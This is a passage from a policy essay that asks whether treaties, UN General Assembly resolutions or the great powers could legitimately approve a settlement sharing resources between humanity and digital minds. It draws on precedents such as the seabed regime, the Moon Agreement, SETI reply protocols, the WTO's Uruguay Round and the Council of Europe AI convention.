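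In a lease sale that month, a New York company provisionally won exploration rights to more than 31 million acres of seabed off American Samoa with a $6 million bid, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). Those waters are under US jurisdiction, so the minerals there are not common heritage.

The American government argues that the seabed regime is a contract among the states that joined it, and that everyone else keeps the older freedom to use the high seas. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, says any unilateral mining would violate international law. Members share her concern, but in July 2026 they could not agree to ask the Law of the Sea tribunal for an advisory opinion and postponed the question for a year. The Authority has also had trouble policing its own contractors. When it asked them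 whether they were complying with its rules, the two sister companies challenged the inquiry before the same tribunal, which ordered the Authority to clarify its procedures.

This dispute exposes a gap in the Authority's mandate. The Authority claims to hold seabed rights on behalf of all mankind, including about 340 million Americans whose government has never agreed to this. The US government represents only about 4% of humanity, but it can license companies to take minerals that the Authority is holding for the other 96%. Extending the veto or the reserved seat would not obviously help, since thirty years of both have not persuaded the United States to join.

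Because of the slow pace, nobody has yet destroyed a habitat that took millions of years to form, so governments can still change their minds. But the pause will last only as long as every state able to mine chooses to respect it.

### The Moon and the high seas

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the same principle to the Moon and other bodies in the solar system, including asteroids. Its parties promised to set up an international regime when mining was about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably among themselves, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration. The agreement came into force in 1984, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left it with 17 parties.

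By contrast, US law has entitled citizens since 2015 to own any resources they extract from an asteroid. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that most future resources lie in space, the example settlement would mainly concern places where the common heritage principle has the least support. The Moon Agreement has very little authority that a new treaty could draw on.

The 2023 treaty on biodiversity in the high seas has done better. It came into force in January 2026, and its parties hold their first conference in early 2027. It covers genetic material from marine organisms, which companies might use in drugs or cosmetics. States disagreed about whether this material is common heritage or free for anyone to take, and the treaty's guiding principles include both common heritage and the freedom of the high seas.

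The negotiators also arranged for payments to start before the parties agree on how to share commercial profits. Until the parties settle on a permanent method, developed countries pay an extra amount into a special fund each year, equal to half their contribution to the treaty's budget. The parties can decide on protected areas by a three-quarters majority if they fail to reach consensus, but a state that objects in time on one of a few permitted grounds need not comply.

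These compromises make the treaty easier to join, and a provisional payment is easier to correct than a permanent share. A settlement could likewise make immediate provisional payments to humans who lose income to digital labour and leave the final division open. The objection procedure would be more dangerous in a settlement, because one large host state that used it to opt out of the cap could create more digital minds than all the other host states together.

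### Who may answer an extraterrestrial signal

In all of these treaties, humans deal only with other humans. The closest precedent for dealing with another kind of mind comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics, a learned society, adopted a declaration that astronomers who detect a signal should verify it, share the evidence and send no reply until appropriate international consultations have taken place.

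The Academy shortened and updated the text in 2010. Signatories now agree not to reply to a confirmed signal without first seeking the guidance and consent of a broadly representative international body, such as the United Nations. The Academy's SETI committee started another revision in 2022. It presented a draft at a congress in Milan in 2024 and an updated version in Sydney in 2025.

The declaration has no legal force. Scientists and institutions adopt it voluntarily, and they cannot commit their governments. The UN has not set up a procedure for giving the consent they promise to seek. In the 1990s the Academy's committee drafted a separate declaration on replies, under which a representative international body would decide whether to answer, and any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind. The draft went to the UN's space committee in 2000, but states never turned it into an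 agreement.

The rule applies only after somebody detects a signal, so it does not stop people from sending messages unprompted. Astronomers at the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico sent one towards a star cluster in 1974. In 2017 a private group used a transmitter in Norway to send music and mathematics lessons towards a star about 12 light years away. Neither group had a mandate from humanity. A company that negotiated with its own digital minds would also lack that mandate, but they could answer at once.

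Still, the astronomers' rule is useful because it applies before anyone knows what the other side wants. People who disagree about whether to reply can agree that no observatory should decide alone. Governments could adopt a similar rule for digital minds: no company or state would promise them a permanent share of resources before an international consultation. Such a rule would be easier to agree on than a settlement. But it would be of little use unless it bound the companies and states able to make such promises, and the astronomers' declaration is not binding.

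### From sharing among humans to sharing with others

The seabed regime shows that states can create a body to act for mankind on a named subject, but not that they could use the same kind of mandate to approve a settlement. Article 137 also provides that the resources of the Area "are not subject to alienation". Nobody may sell them or give them away, although miners may sell the minerals they recover under the Authority's rules. The Authority is a trustee with a duty to keep the property for its beneficiaries. Under the example settlement, humanity would permanently give up 99% of new resources, which a trustee would normally need express permission to do on its beneficiaries' behalf.

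The beneficiaries are different too. In the seabed regime, a state that gets a poor bargain is still part of the mankind for which the Authority acts, and it can argue its case in the Assembly. A digital mind is not part of mankind in any ordinary sense, and the states that own the hardware would be among those representing humanity, with income from digital labour to protect. Council chambers modelled on the Authority's could give countries without data centres a veto, but they would not represent the digital minds.

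The sharing formulas could help divide the human 1% among people, which the example settlement leaves open. But using the same formula to divide resources between humans and digital minds could leave humans with very little. If a billion digital minds with an income of $500 each were added to the three countries in the table, and *η* were 1, the 260 million humans would receive $1 million of the $78 million, because the digital minds would count as desperately poor.

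The digital minds might not be poor. If keeping one alive costs 1/120 as much as keeping a human alive, as in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, then $500 would buy it what $60,000 buys a person. Adjusting for the cost of living would raise the humans' payment to about $47 million. After six more doublings of the digital population, with the fund and all incomes unchanged, the payment would fall to less than $2 million. Human populations change too slowly to cause this problem for the Finance Committee. A formula that counts each digital mind would need something like the limits on copying that Shulman and Bostrom propose.

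## A universal treaty: can states consent for their people?

States negotiated and ratified the texts behind the seabed regime, the Moon Agreement and the high seas treaty. The most familiar way to adopt a settlement with digital minds would be another treaty, open to every state. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a majority cannot impose one on the rest. But if governments accepted a bad settlement, their people would bear the loss. A treaty could legitimately commit those people only if their governments' consent counts as their own.

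### How states make a treaty

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, shows how long it takes to make a treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and states elsewhere can join its treaties. Its committee on AI first met in full in April 2022 and finished negotiating the text in March 2024, as Hoxtell recounts in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). Ministers adopted the text that May, and states began signing in September. By signing, a state shows that it intends to join. It must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it can still decide not to join.

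Ratification is the real commitment, because it is how a state formally accepts the treaty's duties. In most democracies, an important treaty goes to parliament first. Members of the European Parliament approved the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some countries also give voters a say. In Switzerland, 50,000 voters can force a referendum on a treaty that has no end date and no right of withdrawal. The example settlement would be open to such a referendum unless it allowed states to withdraw.

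A treaty enters into force, or takes legal effect, once enough states have ratified it. The AI convention needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, from the EU, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including three from members, before it binds anyone.

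### From a state's consent to a person's

Someone who thinks that a universal treaty would carry everyone's consent has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Everybody belongs to a state whose government can speak for them.
2. That government represents its people, so its agreement counts as theirs.
3. The government agreed freely, without threats or deception.
4. It could have refused, and its people could have lived with the result.
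5. Consent that one generation gives still holds for the next.
6. So if every state ratifies the settlement, everyone alive and everyone born later has consented to it.

Each premise is true of some people and false of others, so the argument covers only part of humanity. The largest gap is in the premise that governments represent their people. International law has almost no test for whether they do, and whoever effectively controls a country can usually ratify treaties for it. A general who seized power last year could accept the example settlement for every citizen and their descendants.

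The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems with the help of thousands of country experts, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. According to its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, live in autocracies. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures effectively restrain the government and protect civil liberties. The United States dropped out of that group in 2025, though it remains an electoral democracy.

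Suppose every state on Earth ratified the settlement. The share of humanity that had consented through its government would depend on which governments count:

| Governments whose consent counts | People covered | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.2 billion | 100% |
| Democracies, with India counted as one | 3.6 billion | 44% |
| Democracies as V-Dem classifies them | 2.2 billion | 26% |
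| Liberal democracies only | 0.6 billion | 7% |

By V-Dem's classification, if every state ratified the treaty, about one person in four would have consented through a democratic government. That figure depends heavily on how a few large countries are classified. V-Dem counts India as an autocracy, but India holds competitive elections and many of its citizens would dispute the label. Indonesia and Mexico also count as autocracies, but they are so close to the line that measurement error could have misplaced them. Counting both as democracies would raise the share to just under a third. Nigeria and Kenya barely qualify as democracies, and without them the share would fall below a quarter.

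The share also changes quickly. The number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, according to Our World in Data, which uses the same classification. If every democracy had ratified a treaty in 2016, it would still be in force in countries where voters can no longer remove the government that administers it.

An autocrat's signature has some value to his people, since rulers want their countries to be rich and a dictator may bargain with foreigners as hard as any elected president. But a ruler who expects to control his country's part of the human 1%, and to tax digital labour as well, has little reason to hold out for more on his subjects' behalf. Excluding autocracies would be worse than including them, since 6 billion people would have no one negotiating for them and China's data centres would be outside the cap. Autocracies should be able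 to join, but nobody should treat their ratification as evidence of what their people want.

Democratic consent has limits too. Voters choose a government for its position on taxes, schools and many other issues, and a party can win office without mentioning a treaty it later ratifies. For a permanent transfer of resources, a parliamentary vote on the finished text is much better evidence of consent than an election two years earlier.

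### People with no state to speak for them

Some people have no government to ratify a treaty for them. The UN refugee agency has counted about 4.4 million people who are stateless or of undetermined nationality, and it believes the true number is higher. Others live in places that cannot join most treaties in their own right. The UN lists 17 non-self-governing territories, such as Western Sahara and New Caledonia, with around 2 million inhabitants in total.

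Taiwan has some 23 million people and an elected government, but most states don't recognise it, and Beijing claims to speak for it. It also makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, so there are both moral and practical reasons to include it in a treaty on digital minds. The WTO admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", which avoids the question of statehood. A settlement could do the same if China accepted it, as it did at the WTO.

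War can separate people from the state that represents them. When Ukraine signed the AI convention in May 2025, it declared that the convention would not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regained control. Ukraine could not promise to carry out a treaty in places it does not govern. If it made the same declaration about the settlement, people in those places could not enforce their share, and Russia could not legitimately accept one for them.

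Indigenous nations are by far the largest of these groups. The UN estimates that 476 million indigenous people live in about 90 countries. Most are citizens, and many can vote, but they are usually a permanent minority in a state that took their land. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to seek their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. The declaration is not binding, and few governments apply it to treaties. The Arctic Council, a forum of eight states, gives six indigenous organisations permanent seats and a right to full consultation, but no vote. With similar seats, indigenous delegates could see drafts of a settlement and object before states adopted it, but the states could still overrule them.

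### When refusing costs too much

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, voids any treaty that a state accepts under an unlawful threat of force. Many developing countries wanted the same rule for economic pressure, but they obtained only a separate declaration condemning it. A state that signs a treaty to avoid economic ruin has therefore legally consented to it.

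The Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, shows how little a state's consent to a treaty can mean. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT of 1947, members gave one another their most favourable tariffs, so developing countries had access to rich markets without opening their own very far. *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg 2009) describes a plan that American and European officials settled on in 1991 and called "the power play". The United States and Europe would leave the old agreement and sign a new one with the same content. Other countries could regain the favourable tariffs only if they accepted every WTO agreement, including several that most developing countries had already rejected. Any country that refused risked losing access to the two largest markets in the world.

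All the countries that joined the WTO had formally agreed. Buchanan and Keohane cite Steinberg's earlier research on the episode as a discussion of consent that was "merely nominal", because the alternatives for poor countries were so unattractive. B. L. Das, a former Indian ambassador to the GATT, saw the same thing in trade talks generally. In a passage in *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003), a report by the campaign group Focus on the Global South, he describes negotiators who oppose a proposal almost to the end. They drop the objection and "remain sullenly silent" when pressure mounts on their capitals or every other country gives way. At that point, blocking agreement seems more harmful than the obligations they will face in later years.

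Washington and Brussels could reply that nobody is obliged to offer favourable trade terms to a country that won't reciprocate. That is a fair answer to a new applicant, but a weaker one to a country that has built its export industries on a promise its partners are about to withdraw. The host states could do the same with digital labour, first letting poor countries come to depend on cheap medical and engineering work by digital minds, then making continued access conditional on joining the settlement. A country whose hospitals ran on that work could hardly refuse to join.

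Steinberg also explains how developing countries later became able to refuse. They began to negotiate as blocs and to link many issues together, which made it harder to win over one member with a concession on one product. Separate trade deals also helped. By 2009 the Europeans had such deals with about 40 countries and the United States with 15, each promising favourable tariffs, so neither could take those tariffs away just by leaving the WTO. Such promises now look less secure, because in 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Australia and South Korea despite its agreements with them. Still, poor countries could refuse a settlement more easily if they had secured long-term access to computing power before the negotiations began.

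People born after a treaty is ratified have no way to refuse it. International law generally lets a newly independent colony start without the treaties its ruler made for it, because its people had no say in them. A new generation in an existing state had no say either, but it has no such right. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties originally meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

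### What governments traded away in the AI convention

The governments that drafted the AI convention were unusually like-minded, but they still left out much of what they had set out to regulate. The drafting committee included the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, among them the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China, India and all African states were absent.

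Civil society groups could attend the plenary meetings but not the drafting group, where states settled the wording in private. Governments said excluding them would speed up the work and prevent leaks. The drafting papers were also confidential, so groups in the plenary could not show them to the people they represented. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) records a joint letter in which groups on the committee protested against the exclusion. The groups still won some changes, including a duty to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights. Companies such as Meta and Microsoft also attended but spoke little, because they saw early on that the treaty would place almost no burden on them.

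The longest disputes concerned private companies and national security. European officials wanted the treaty to cover companies in every state that did not opt out. The United States would accept duties only for public bodies and their contractors, since Congress had passed no general law on AI companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. American officials did want the treaty to cover national security, partly because a government that abuses human rights would then find it harder to join. The EU's negotiators had no mandate from the member states to agree to this.

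Each side kept the exemption that mattered most to it. States must address the risks from private AI in some way, but can choose whether to apply the treaty's full obligations to companies. The treaty does not cover national security. The Council's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, regretted that it treats public and private bodies unequally.

Negotiators accepted the weaker text because they wanted more countries to join, especially the United States. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and President Trump has since revoked the executive order on AI on which the American position was based. The weaker text still allows governments to do more, and Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations to private companies in full.

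Similar exemptions would ruin the example settlement. Suppose companies ran 90% of the digital minds in a host state and its security services ran another 5%. A cap modeled on the convention would firmly cover only the remaining 5%, and the state could truthfully report that it was complying. Companies would have a strong reason to fight for the exemption this time, because the cap would limit their workforce.

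### Why require consent at all?

The best reason for a settlement to require states' consent is that a right to refuse protects weak societies from strong ones. This reason holds even if poor states' consent is often nominal and autocracies' consent is little evidence of what their people want.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls treats peoples as equal parties to the agreements that bind them. He includes undemocratic societies he calls "decent", which respect basic human rights and consult their members. Rawls tests the principles of international law by asking what representatives would accept if they did not know their own people's size, wealth or strength. A delegate who might represent either the United States or Malawi would hardly agree to a settlement that sent nearly all the income from digital labour to the host states. Real negotiators know whom they represent,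 so on this view their agreement is much weaker evidence that the terms are fair.

Thomas Christiano's fair democratic association also depends on a real freedom to decline, which many countries lacked in the Uruguay Round. The legal scholar Samantha Besson gives consent a narrower role. In *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making. Dissolving the Paradox*, Besson (2016) starts from the puzzle that states reasonably disagree about what international law should be, yet no state can be bound by a new rule without agreeing to it. She argues that the disagreement itself justifies requiring consent, because when democratic peoples reasonably differ, each should be able to keep out of a rule it rejects. In *Law Beyond the State*, she accepts that consent cannot explain why international law is valid but maintains that it is still important in how states make that law.

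Her view fits the choice between 1% and 10% well, since reasonable people could support either. It gives much less protection to people under autocracies, whose governments cannot claim to express a democratic disagreement.

The main argument against requiring consent is that doing so favours the status quo. *The Consent Problem in International Law*, a working paper by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, points out that when every affected state must agree, states can adopt only changes that benefit all of them. Suppose a cap on digital minds would be worth $10 billion a year to each of 190 countries but would cost each of three host states $50 billion a year. The world would gain $1.75 trillion a year, but the three host states would refuse. In *Against Consent* (2012), Guzman therefore calls for more international law that does not depend on every state's agreement.

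The winners could pay the losers instead. In this example, less than a tenth of the winners' gains would cover the host states' $150 billion loss. A powerful state could then demand payment for its consent rather than hold an absolute veto, though the host states might demand far more than their costs, as the industrial countries did over the seabed.

Guzman's argument is more dangerous in a settlement with digital minds than in trade or climate policy. He counts gains and losses among human societies. If negotiators also counted the well-being of super-beneficiaries, a rule that impoverished every human could easily raise total well-being. Waiving consent for such rules would remove the protection that humans most need in this negotiation, and digital minds could one day need the same protection against humans.

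### The example settlement as a treaty

If every UN member signed and ratified the settlement through this process, it would do well on some of the six tests and badly on others.

| Test | Result for the settlement as a universal treaty |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Governments approve this particular text, which no general charter can match. At most about 26% of humanity consents through a democratic government. |
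| Representation | Countries without data centres have a seat. Taiwan, stateless people and most indigenous nations do not. |
| Accountability | Voters in democracies can punish ministers who ratify, but removing the ministers does not undo the treaty. Secret drafting hides who conceded what. |
| Competence | Host states have the legal power to inspect data centres. They also do the counting, and they gain by undercounting. |
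| Treatment of dissenters | A state that refuses has no duties under the treaty. The host states can still make refusal ruinous by withholding digital labour. |
| Revisability | There is no end date, and under the usual rule an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a host state could keep the old terms. |

Better procedures could improve several of these results. Negotiators could publish their drafts, give seats to peoples without a state and require a separate parliamentary vote on the human share. Host states could promise in advance not to cut off countries that declined to join. None of these changes would give the 6 billion people under autocracies a say.

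The cap is easier to justify by treaty than the 1% share. Governments already license factories and power stations on their own territory, so they would be using an existing power if they agreed to limit the digital minds created there. But no electorate has given its government the power to permanently give up a claim to most of the solar system's resources. A government that wanted to do so would need to ask its people first, and most governments could not hold a credible vote.

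## A mandate from the UN General Assembly

A treaty on digital minds could take a decade to negotiate and would bind only the states that ratified it. The UN General Assembly could vote on the example settlement within months, but it would do so by resolution, and most of its resolutions are not legally binding.

### What the Assembly can do

The UN Charter of 1945 lets the Assembly discuss almost any international question and make recommendations to states, except on disputes that the Security Council is handling. Each state has one vote. "Important questions", such as peace and security or the admission of new members, need a two-thirds majority, and other questions need a simple majority. Abstentions don't count, so a resolution can pass with the support of a minority of members. The Assembly sometimes calls a resolution a declaration when it wants to state a principle, but the name adds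 no legal force.

The Assembly can bind states on the UN's own affairs. It sets the regular budget, about $3.5 billion for 2026, and decides how much of it each state must pay. A member that falls two full years behind loses its vote. But the Assembly has not always enforced even this power against strong states. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping missions they opposed. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that the UN could charge its members for the missions. The Assembly avoided a confrontation by conducting nearly all of its 1964 session without voting, and neither country lost its vote.

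The Assembly can also create subsidiary bodies, such as the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. It gave one such body authority over a country's resources. In 1966 the Assembly ended South Africa's mandate to administer the territory that is now Namibia, and a year later it created a council to govern the territory until independence. In 1974 the council forbade anyone to extract Namibia's natural resources without its permission. South Africa stayed in Namibia, and foreign companies kept mining there until independence in 1990.

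South Africa held Namibia under a League of Nations mandate. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that the General Assembly could end that mandate, because the Assembly had taken over the League's role of supervising it. No state holds asteroids or data centres under a similar arrangement, so the Assembly could not rely on the Namibian precedent to claim them for humanity.

Finally, the Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question. In 2023, on Vanuatu's initiative, it asked what states must do about climate change. The Court replied in 2025 that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. Such opinions are not binding, but governments and national courts can rely on them. The Assembly could ask whether states may sign away most of space's resources, given that the Outer Space Treaty makes the exploration and use of space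 "the province of all mankind".

### From declaration to law

States sometimes turn a declaration into a treaty. The Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space passed unanimously, and most of its principles reappeared in the Outer Space Treaty four years later. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two treaties that made most of its rights binding on their parties entered into force only in 1976.

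A declaration can also contribute to customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe that the law requires it. Votes in the Assembly are evidence of what states believe. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court found that a long series of resolutions condemning the use of these weapons did not establish a legal ban, partly because many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. A state can usually escape a new customary rule by objecting consistently while the rule is forming.

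A resolution on the human share is riskier than it looks because it could harden into binding law. Governments might vote for a 1% share as a harmless aspiration, then find decades later that courts and other states treat it as law. Parliaments would never have ratified it, so the people who lost the other 99% would have had even less say than under a treaty.

### What assemblies have declared about humans

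International assemblies have declared several times what human beings are and what they owe one another. In November 1997 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the human genome by acclamation. It describes the genome as the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" and rejects human reproductive cloning. The General Assembly endorsed the declaration without a vote the following year. UNESCO's members also declared in 1997 that living generations have a responsibility to safeguard the needs and interests of future ones. A permanent settlement of humanity's share could easily violate that responsibility.

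Neither declaration forced a government to give up anything it wanted. The General Assembly found it much harder to agree when some members had research programmes to protect. In 2001 it began work on a treaty against reproductive cloning, which almost every government wanted to ban. Members disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which researchers create an embryo and destroy it about a week later to obtain stem cells. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban both kinds, while Britain and others wanted to leave therapeutic cloning to national law.

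After four years the Assembly gave up on a treaty on human cloning and settled for a declaration. Its legal committee approved the text by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The full Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent. The declaration calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. South Africa's delegate said the language was deliberately ambiguous so that states could continue their research.

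Only 44% of the members had voted for the declaration, and China, India, Brazil, Japan, France and Britain had voted against it. President Bush nevertheless said that the United States and the international community "have now spoken clearly" (Fox News, 2015). Britain's ambassador called the declaration "a weak, non-binding political statement" that would not affect his country's support for stem cell research. South Korea, Thailand and the Netherlands also pointed out that it was not binding.

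No UN treaty on cloning has followed. In 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, which was legal there even though the United States had voted for the declaration. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, but most of them opposed the practice before the vote.

A settlement with digital minds could fail for a similar reason. Governments agreed about reproductive cloning but did not get a treaty on it because they disagreed about the moral status of an embryo. Most governments might accept a temporary limit on copying digital minds, yet fail to adopt one if the text also had to settle whether those minds are conscious.

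### UNESCO and legal personality for AI

In 2021, 193 UNESCO member states came closer to addressing the status of digital minds when they adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by acclamation. Paragraph 68 provides that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves". Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, such as owning property or suing in court. The clause is part of a passage on liability, under which people or existing legal entities must always bear ultimate responsibility for what AI systems do. States apply the recommendation voluntarily.

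The clause is therefore an early position on what digital minds may do in law, but not on whether they matter morally. Companies have legal personality although they feel nothing, and most countries protect animals from cruelty without giving them legal personality. A government could follow paragraph 68 and still ban cruelty to digital minds. The recommendation defines AI systems as information-processing technologies, and its preamble lists animal welfare among the things they might affect.

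However, the clause would matter greatly under the example settlement. If digital minds could hold their 99% of new resources only through trustees, the settlement might appear to divide those resources between humans and digital minds but in practice give most of them to the owners of data centres.

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) bases the clause on the principle of human oversight. It records "a strong consensus" among governments for keeping it, but Japan warned against ruling the subject out, arguing that there was no international consensus and that the issue might become relevant later.

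UNESCO consulted widely by the standards of international organisations. Its director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all regions, who wrote the first draft and revised it after a public consultation in the summer of 2020. A citizen deliberation led by researchers in Montreal drew 611 participants from more than 54 countries, according to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Only 48 member states sent written comments, and 102 took part in the formal negotiations. The United States had left UNESCO and attended as an observer. All of these discussions were about rules for a technology, and the 611 volunteers could not have authorised a decision about the legal future of another kind of mind even if asked.

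### Recorded votes on AI

No state asked for a vote when the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, but the agreement lasted less than six months. In February 2026, the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members and lost heavily. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted for the panel. The American delegate told the Assembly to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because it objected to an expert Russia had nominated.

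*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of the 194 speakers in the Assembly's annual debate in September raised AI, while only five had done so four years earlier. The report also quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

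The Assembly's economic committee was more evenly split in November 2026 over a Russian resolution to support the panel and the Dialogue and affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian uses of AI. It approved the resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian site 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), citing the news agency TASS, gives 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the European Union were against. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

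The following table compares three of these votes, using EconoTimes' count for the last one.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Support among votes for and against | Support among all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning declaration, 2005 | 84 | 34 | 37 | 36 | 71% | 44% |
| Members of the AI panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 | 98% | 61% |
| Russian text on AI, committee vote, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 | 58% | 41% |

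Fewer than half the members voted for the cloning declaration, but it would still have passed under the two-thirds rule for important questions. The Russian text would have failed. If the Assembly ever votes on a share of all future resources, it should at least treat the subject as an important question and require support from two thirds of all its members, counting those that abstain or are absent in the total.

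Even a large Assembly majority can achieve little, as the case of autonomous weapons shows. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Separate UN weapons talks in November ended with no commitment to binding rules, only a promise to continue discussing them within two years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the arms producers that opposed regulation.

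### Whom the delegates speak for

Supporters of an Assembly mandate can point out that no other political body includes nearly every state on equal terms. Vanuatu's vote counts as much as China's, and small countries can put subjects on the agenda that large ones would rather avoid, as Malta did with the seabed. Delegates debate in public and can explain their votes. Singapore's reasons for opposing the cloning declaration were public the same day, whereas states drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention behind closed doors.

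Each state has one vote in the General Assembly regardless of its population, so a majority of states can represent a minority of humanity. Ambassadors normally vote on instructions from their foreign ministries, and a resolution does not need approval from national parliaments. Citizens may never learn how their country voted, which makes it hard for them to punish anyone for the vote. Under an autocracy, they usually could not do so even if they knew.

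Bloc voting makes it less plausible that an Assembly vote reflects 193 independent judgements. Mali's delegate said he would have abstained on the cloning declaration to follow the common position of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, an association of Muslim-majority states. But Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Bangladesh broke with that position and voted for the declaration. The Group of 77 developing countries, which makes up about two thirds of the Assembly, also split over the Russian text on AI. Paraguay voted against it, and Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.

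Blocs can also help small states, many of which cannot afford experts on every subject. In negotiating a settlement with digital minds, a poor country might do better with a shared negotiator than with a lone diplomat who has had little time to study the text. But the bloc might trade away the human share for something its leading members want more, such as cheap access to computing power.

### The example settlement as a resolution

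Suppose the Assembly adopted the example settlement, as a recommendation to states, by the same 84 votes to 34 as the cloning declaration.

| Test | Result for the settlement as a resolution |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | The Assembly relies on a general charter. Nobody has empowered it to give up resources for humanity, and no parliament has to approve the text. |
| Representation | Every UN member has a vote, including countries without data centres. Taiwan, stateless people and indigenous nations do not, and many delegations miss votes. |
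| Accountability | A recorded vote shows which governments supported the settlement, but their citizens have few ways to make them answer for it. |
| Competence | The Assembly can commission research and request legal advice. It cannot inspect a data centre or enforce a cap. |
| Treatment of dissenters | A state that votes no keeps its existing rights, though it may have to keep objecting to avoid a later customary rule. |
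| Revisability | A later majority can replace the resolution, unless states have already built a treaty or a customary rule on it. |

The settlement does well on the last two tests mainly because the resolution would decide so little. If the United States and China ignored the cap and every other country obeyed it, the cap would cover about a tenth of digital minds, assuming they were spread across countries like today's leading AI supercomputers. The 1% share might have more effect than the cap, because companies and governments that wanted the other 99% could cite the vote as proof that humanity had agreed.

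The Assembly has a better claim to adopt a temporary rule of restraint, modelled on the astronomers' promise to consult before replying to an extraterrestrial signal. It could ask states and companies to make no permanent promises to digital minds, and renew the request every year. The Assembly's general power to make recommendations would be enough, because the request would not give away anything that belongs to anyone. It would work only if the few states that host most of the computing hardware complied.

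## A mandate from the great powers

Any limit on digital minds depends on the few states that host most of the computing hardware, so one response is to let those states write the rules. They could act through the UN Security Council, a deal between the United States and China, or a coalition that one of them leads. Any of these could enforce a settlement better than the General Assembly, but most of humanity would have no vote on the terms.

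### What the Security Council can do

The UN Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, unless it is procedural. The five permanent members have about a quarter of the world's population. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia has a permanent seat.

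Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, and its decisions can bind every UN member. The Council has used this power to divide the income from a natural resource. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council made Iraq pay compensation from its oil export revenue, at first up to 30% and later 5%. About 1.5 million claimants received $52.4 billion, and the payments ended in 2022.

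Iraq owed that money for damage it had done, and it stopped paying once it had met the claims. Under the example settlement, people who had harmed nobody would give up 99% of new resources indefinitely. The Council would also have to explain how this kept the peace. It could perhaps justify a cap if states were close to war over unchecked copying, but a temporary danger could hardly require a permanent division of the solar system.

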